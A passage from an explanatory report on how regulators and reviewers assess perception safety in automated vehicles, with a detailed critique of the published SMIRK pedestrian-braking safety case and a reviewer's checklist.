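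Dividing perception failures between a safety team and a security team makes little sense, because a network may fail in the same way whether rust or a sticker hides a given part of a sign. The safety team would investigate the rust, but perhaps nobody would investigate the sticker. A manufacturer can avoid this by keeping one list of perception failures for both teams and making one person responsible for it.

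### What regulators required in late 2026

As of early December 2026, none of the main UN, EU, UK, Chinese or US rules appears to require manufacturers to test a car's perception against adversarial examples. The UN, EU and Chinese rules do require manufacturers to provide evidence of safety, so manufacturers have to be able to defend their choice of tests. The rules don't seem to prescribe how to choose them.

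A UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulations come in two versions because countries approve vehicles in different ways. Countries such as the US and China can write Global Technical Regulation No. 26 into their own law. Regulation No. 185 is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and it was not yet in force in early December. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July, and it becomes binding unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, by late January 2027.

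GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary on a site that follows vehicle rules, reports that the global regulation requires manufacturers to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, write a safety case for the whole driving task, and monitor their cars after release. In March a co-chair of the drafting group explained that both versions rely more on company processes, the safety case and monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks, according to minutes reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems : Proposal for a new UN Regulation* (2026).

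Without pass marks, much depends on how thoroughly assessors examine a manufacturer's evidence. In April 2026 the engineering society SAE proposed that assessors could name situations missing from a manufacturer's tests and ask for more evidence, according to GlobalAutoRegs. An assessor could then ask for tests with stickers and glare even if the rules never mention them. The drafters also expect to revise the rules. In October the European Commission listed safety case evidence as one of the subjects that need more work, GlobalAutoRegs reports.

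China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The system has to be at least as safe as a competent, attentive human driver. SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System* describes three checks: a review of the company's ability to manage safety, an audit of its safety documents, and tests by an independent laboratory. China has also drafted six guidance documents on AI in vehicles, including one on testing end-to-end systems, and was taking comments until 10 December. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial guide compiled with the help of language models, lists them.

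The European Union requires makers of fully automated vehicles to document that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk to occupants or other road users in the relevant scenarios throughout its lifetime. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk AI systems should resist where appropriate. The Act doesn't apply this duty directly to cars, which have their own approval rules, but only requires the Commission to take it into account when writing those rules.

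In the UK, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 calls for safety principles that hold automated cars to at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. In 2025 the government set a target of bringing the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

The US has traditionally let manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of approving them before sale. NHTSA (2026) asked for public comments on the draft UN regulation, including how it might relate to future US action. The agency also said in a notice that it wants to renew its requirement that companies report incidents involving automated systems. These reports reveal failures only after they happen on the road.

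### SMIRK, a published safety case

Manufacturers rarely publish a complete safety case, but Borg and colleagues published one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians in a simulator. They followed AMLAS, a method that Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues developed at the University of York (*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021). AMLAS provides reusable outlines of safety arguments and a process for producing the evidence. Its six stages cover the scope of the safety case, the requirements, the data, the training, the testing of the network and its integration into the whole system. Together they require 34 documents and other items, including the datasets and the trained network.

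SMIRK is intended only for a single-lane country road in clear daylight at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright and either stands still or moves in a straight line. When radar shows that the car will reach an object in less than four seconds, a small YOLO detector checks whether the object is a pedestrian. A second network, part of a "safety cage", then compares the object with the training images and rejects it if it looks too unfamiliar. The cage is meant to stop the car from braking for a traffic cone, for example. The researchers considered needless braking harder for a driver to correct than a missed pedestrian, because the driver can still brake for the pedestrian.

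They generated 4,928 simulated scenes with eight human figures and 100 scenes with simple shapes such as cones. They trained the network on three of the figures, tested it on two others during development and kept the last three for the final tests: a businesswoman, a child and a male construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not helped develop the network ran those tests on 208,884 images.

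| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | With safety cage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 metres | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 metres | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per 100 images within 80 metres | At most 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.015 |
| Five-frame sequences with more than one miss | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The table doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that SMIRK met all its requirements. The network made too many false detections without the cage, and with the cage it missed pedestrians more than once in 2.3% of five-frame sequences. The written requirement allows only 1%, but the test report used a limit of 3%, so the result passed.

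A more serious problem is that the published results imply SMIRK missed the construction worker in about 8% of images within 50 metres, which is above the 7% limit. The cage raised the number of images with missed pedestrians by 2,762, all within 50 metres of the car, and the worker accounts for 2,546 of these, or 92%. The 8% estimate follows because the three pedestrian figures appear in almost equal numbers of images. SMIRK must also recognise pedestrians whatever they look like. The researchers examined children as the most difficult group and didn't comment on the worker, probably because the network had few problems with him before they added the cage.

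The frame count may also understate the danger. Once the cage rejects an object, it keeps rejecting that object whatever later frames show. Wrongly rejecting a person once at 40 metres could therefore stop SMIRK from braking for them at all.

This didn't happen in the closed-loop tests. SMIRK never braked for the simple shapes, and it braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, avoiding a collision in 23. In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, and braking had almost no effect. But only four of the 25 scenarios involved the construction worker, and in those the car drove at no more than 46 km/h.

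The researchers chose the 25 scenarios from 2,430 combinations of appearance, position, speed and direction. They say the set covers every pair of values, such as a child and a fast car, but it can't, because six appearances and five crossing angles alone make 30 pairs and each scenario can cover only one of them. Some pairs may have been left out because they could not be turned into a collision, but the missing pairs include the worker in front of a fast car.

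Borg and colleagues acknowledge other gaps. With the cage on, SMIRK found only 78% of pedestrians who were partly outside the picture. The cage doesn't work reliably within ten metres, so SMIRK switches it off there. All the human figures have the same radar reflection. Scenes contain only what somebody has programmed, so the network had few chances to mistake other objects for people. The researchers gave security a low priority because ISO 21448 excludes it. They also warn that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

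The pass marks are another weak point. The researchers adapted them from earlier work on pedestrian detection and checked that SMIRK could reach them, rather than deriving them from an acceptable number of collisions. Meeting them therefore shows that SMIRK reached a level that seemed achievable, which may differ from a safe level.

Outsiders can find these errors only because the researchers published their requirements and results in such detail. The final test data properly tested both networks on something new, the worker's appearance. The failure was in the later use of overall averages, which obscured the result.

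### Whether ranked tests count as evidence

Borg and colleagues based their evidence on a systematic grid of scenes, which they consider a necessary starting point for a safety argument. They left searching for failures to future work, but see it as a useful addition that can pinpoint weaknesses and guide changes.

Their results suggest that the addition is worthwhile, since a reviewer who looked at 20 random images from those the cage wrongly rejected would have seen the same construction worker in about 18 of them. This check would take a few minutes and reveal a pattern that cannot be seen from the overall miss rate of 3.2%. Ranking can help people find such patterns in unlabelled recordings by showing them likely failures early, when engineers still have time to change the training data or choose another sensor. It also makes better use of labels, since a random sample may contain too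 few failures for engineers to see what the failures have in common.

A log of the search is also evidence of effort. It can show, for example, that engineers ranked two million frames by a named score, labelled the top 5,000, found 60 groups of failures, and found only one new group in the last 1,000 frames they labelled. An assessor has little to check in a statement that engineers "tested the network thoroughly", but with the log they can repeat part of the search or ask why the team left out night drives.

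Even a long search can miss whole kinds of failure, such as the detector drawing no box around a pedestrian. A grid of scenarios at least shows which combinations of variables the team tried. GlobalAutoRegs lists a proposal to amend a UN document so that it gives scenario coverage, assessed with ISO 34502, as an example of evidence. Coverage can also miss failures, since a grid can't include a variable that nobody thought of.

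Ranked results also apply to only one version of the network. According to a UN working group's paper that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, a retrained network is a new version that must be validated, verified and assessed again. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in October 2026 the Netherlands proposed regulating AI in vehicles through company processes, partly to avoid approving every model update again. Annual approval would be slow for software that changes every month, but any update can introduce a fault, as Waymo's school-bus recall showed. If regulators accept the Dutch approach, they should at least expect companies to search for faults again after each update.

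Incentives are perhaps the biggest problem. A search may find few failures because the network is good or because the search is bad, and a company with a launch date benefits from a bad search. Suppose a team labels four batches of 500 frames from the top of a ranking, finds 40, 15, 4 and 0 new groups of failures, and then stops and reports that it has exhausted the search. If the remaining 98,000 frames contain 300 confident misses, the team has exhausted only the failures that the ranking can find. Labelling another 500 frames at random would have a 78% chance of finding at least one of the 300.

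An assessor can test the search by hiding 50 known failures in the pool, including some where the model was confident, and counting how many the ranking brings to the top. The assessor can also compare two searches using capture-recapture, which SMIRK's developers used to estimate how much work remained on a document after reviewers had read it independently. If one method finds 30 groups of failures, another finds 20, and 12 appear in both, the first method has found 60% of the second's groups. Assuming it found the same share of all the groups, the pool holds roughly 30/0.6 = 50. The two methods together have found 38, so about 12 remain. If both methods miss confident errors, the true number is higher.

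Ranked tests are good evidence that engineers searched for weaknesses, provided the record includes how they searched and why they stopped. They support a claim about how often the detector responds in time only if the safety case also explains how testers weighted the results.

### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer can start with these questions:

1. Which software version, places, speeds and weather does the safety case cover, and is that the version on the road?
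2. How did the company get from an acceptable number of collisions to each pass mark, and did it set the mark before it saw the results?
3. Does the limit in each test report match the written requirement?
4. Which results come from random samples and which from ranked tests?
5. How many separate drives do the frames come from?
6. Do the results hold for each group of road users, with every filter and safety mechanism switched on?
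7. What did the candidate pool leave out, and who checked that the altered images were still valid?
8. How did the team rank the tests, when did it stop, and how many frames did it label from the bottom of the list?
9. Did the attackers know about the defences, and did they attack this version of the network?
10. Who is responsible for failures that both weather and vandals can cause?
11. Did the closed-loop tests include the software's real delay, and did testers repeat some simulated passes on a track?
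12. Which result from the road would make the company limit or suspend driving, and who can order it?

A reviewer with only a day could trace one serious failure through the documents, from the frame where a tester first saw it to the suspected cause, the repair, the retest and the version now on the road. If the company can't produce one of those records for a known failure, the reviewer has good reason to doubt its claims about undiscovered ones.
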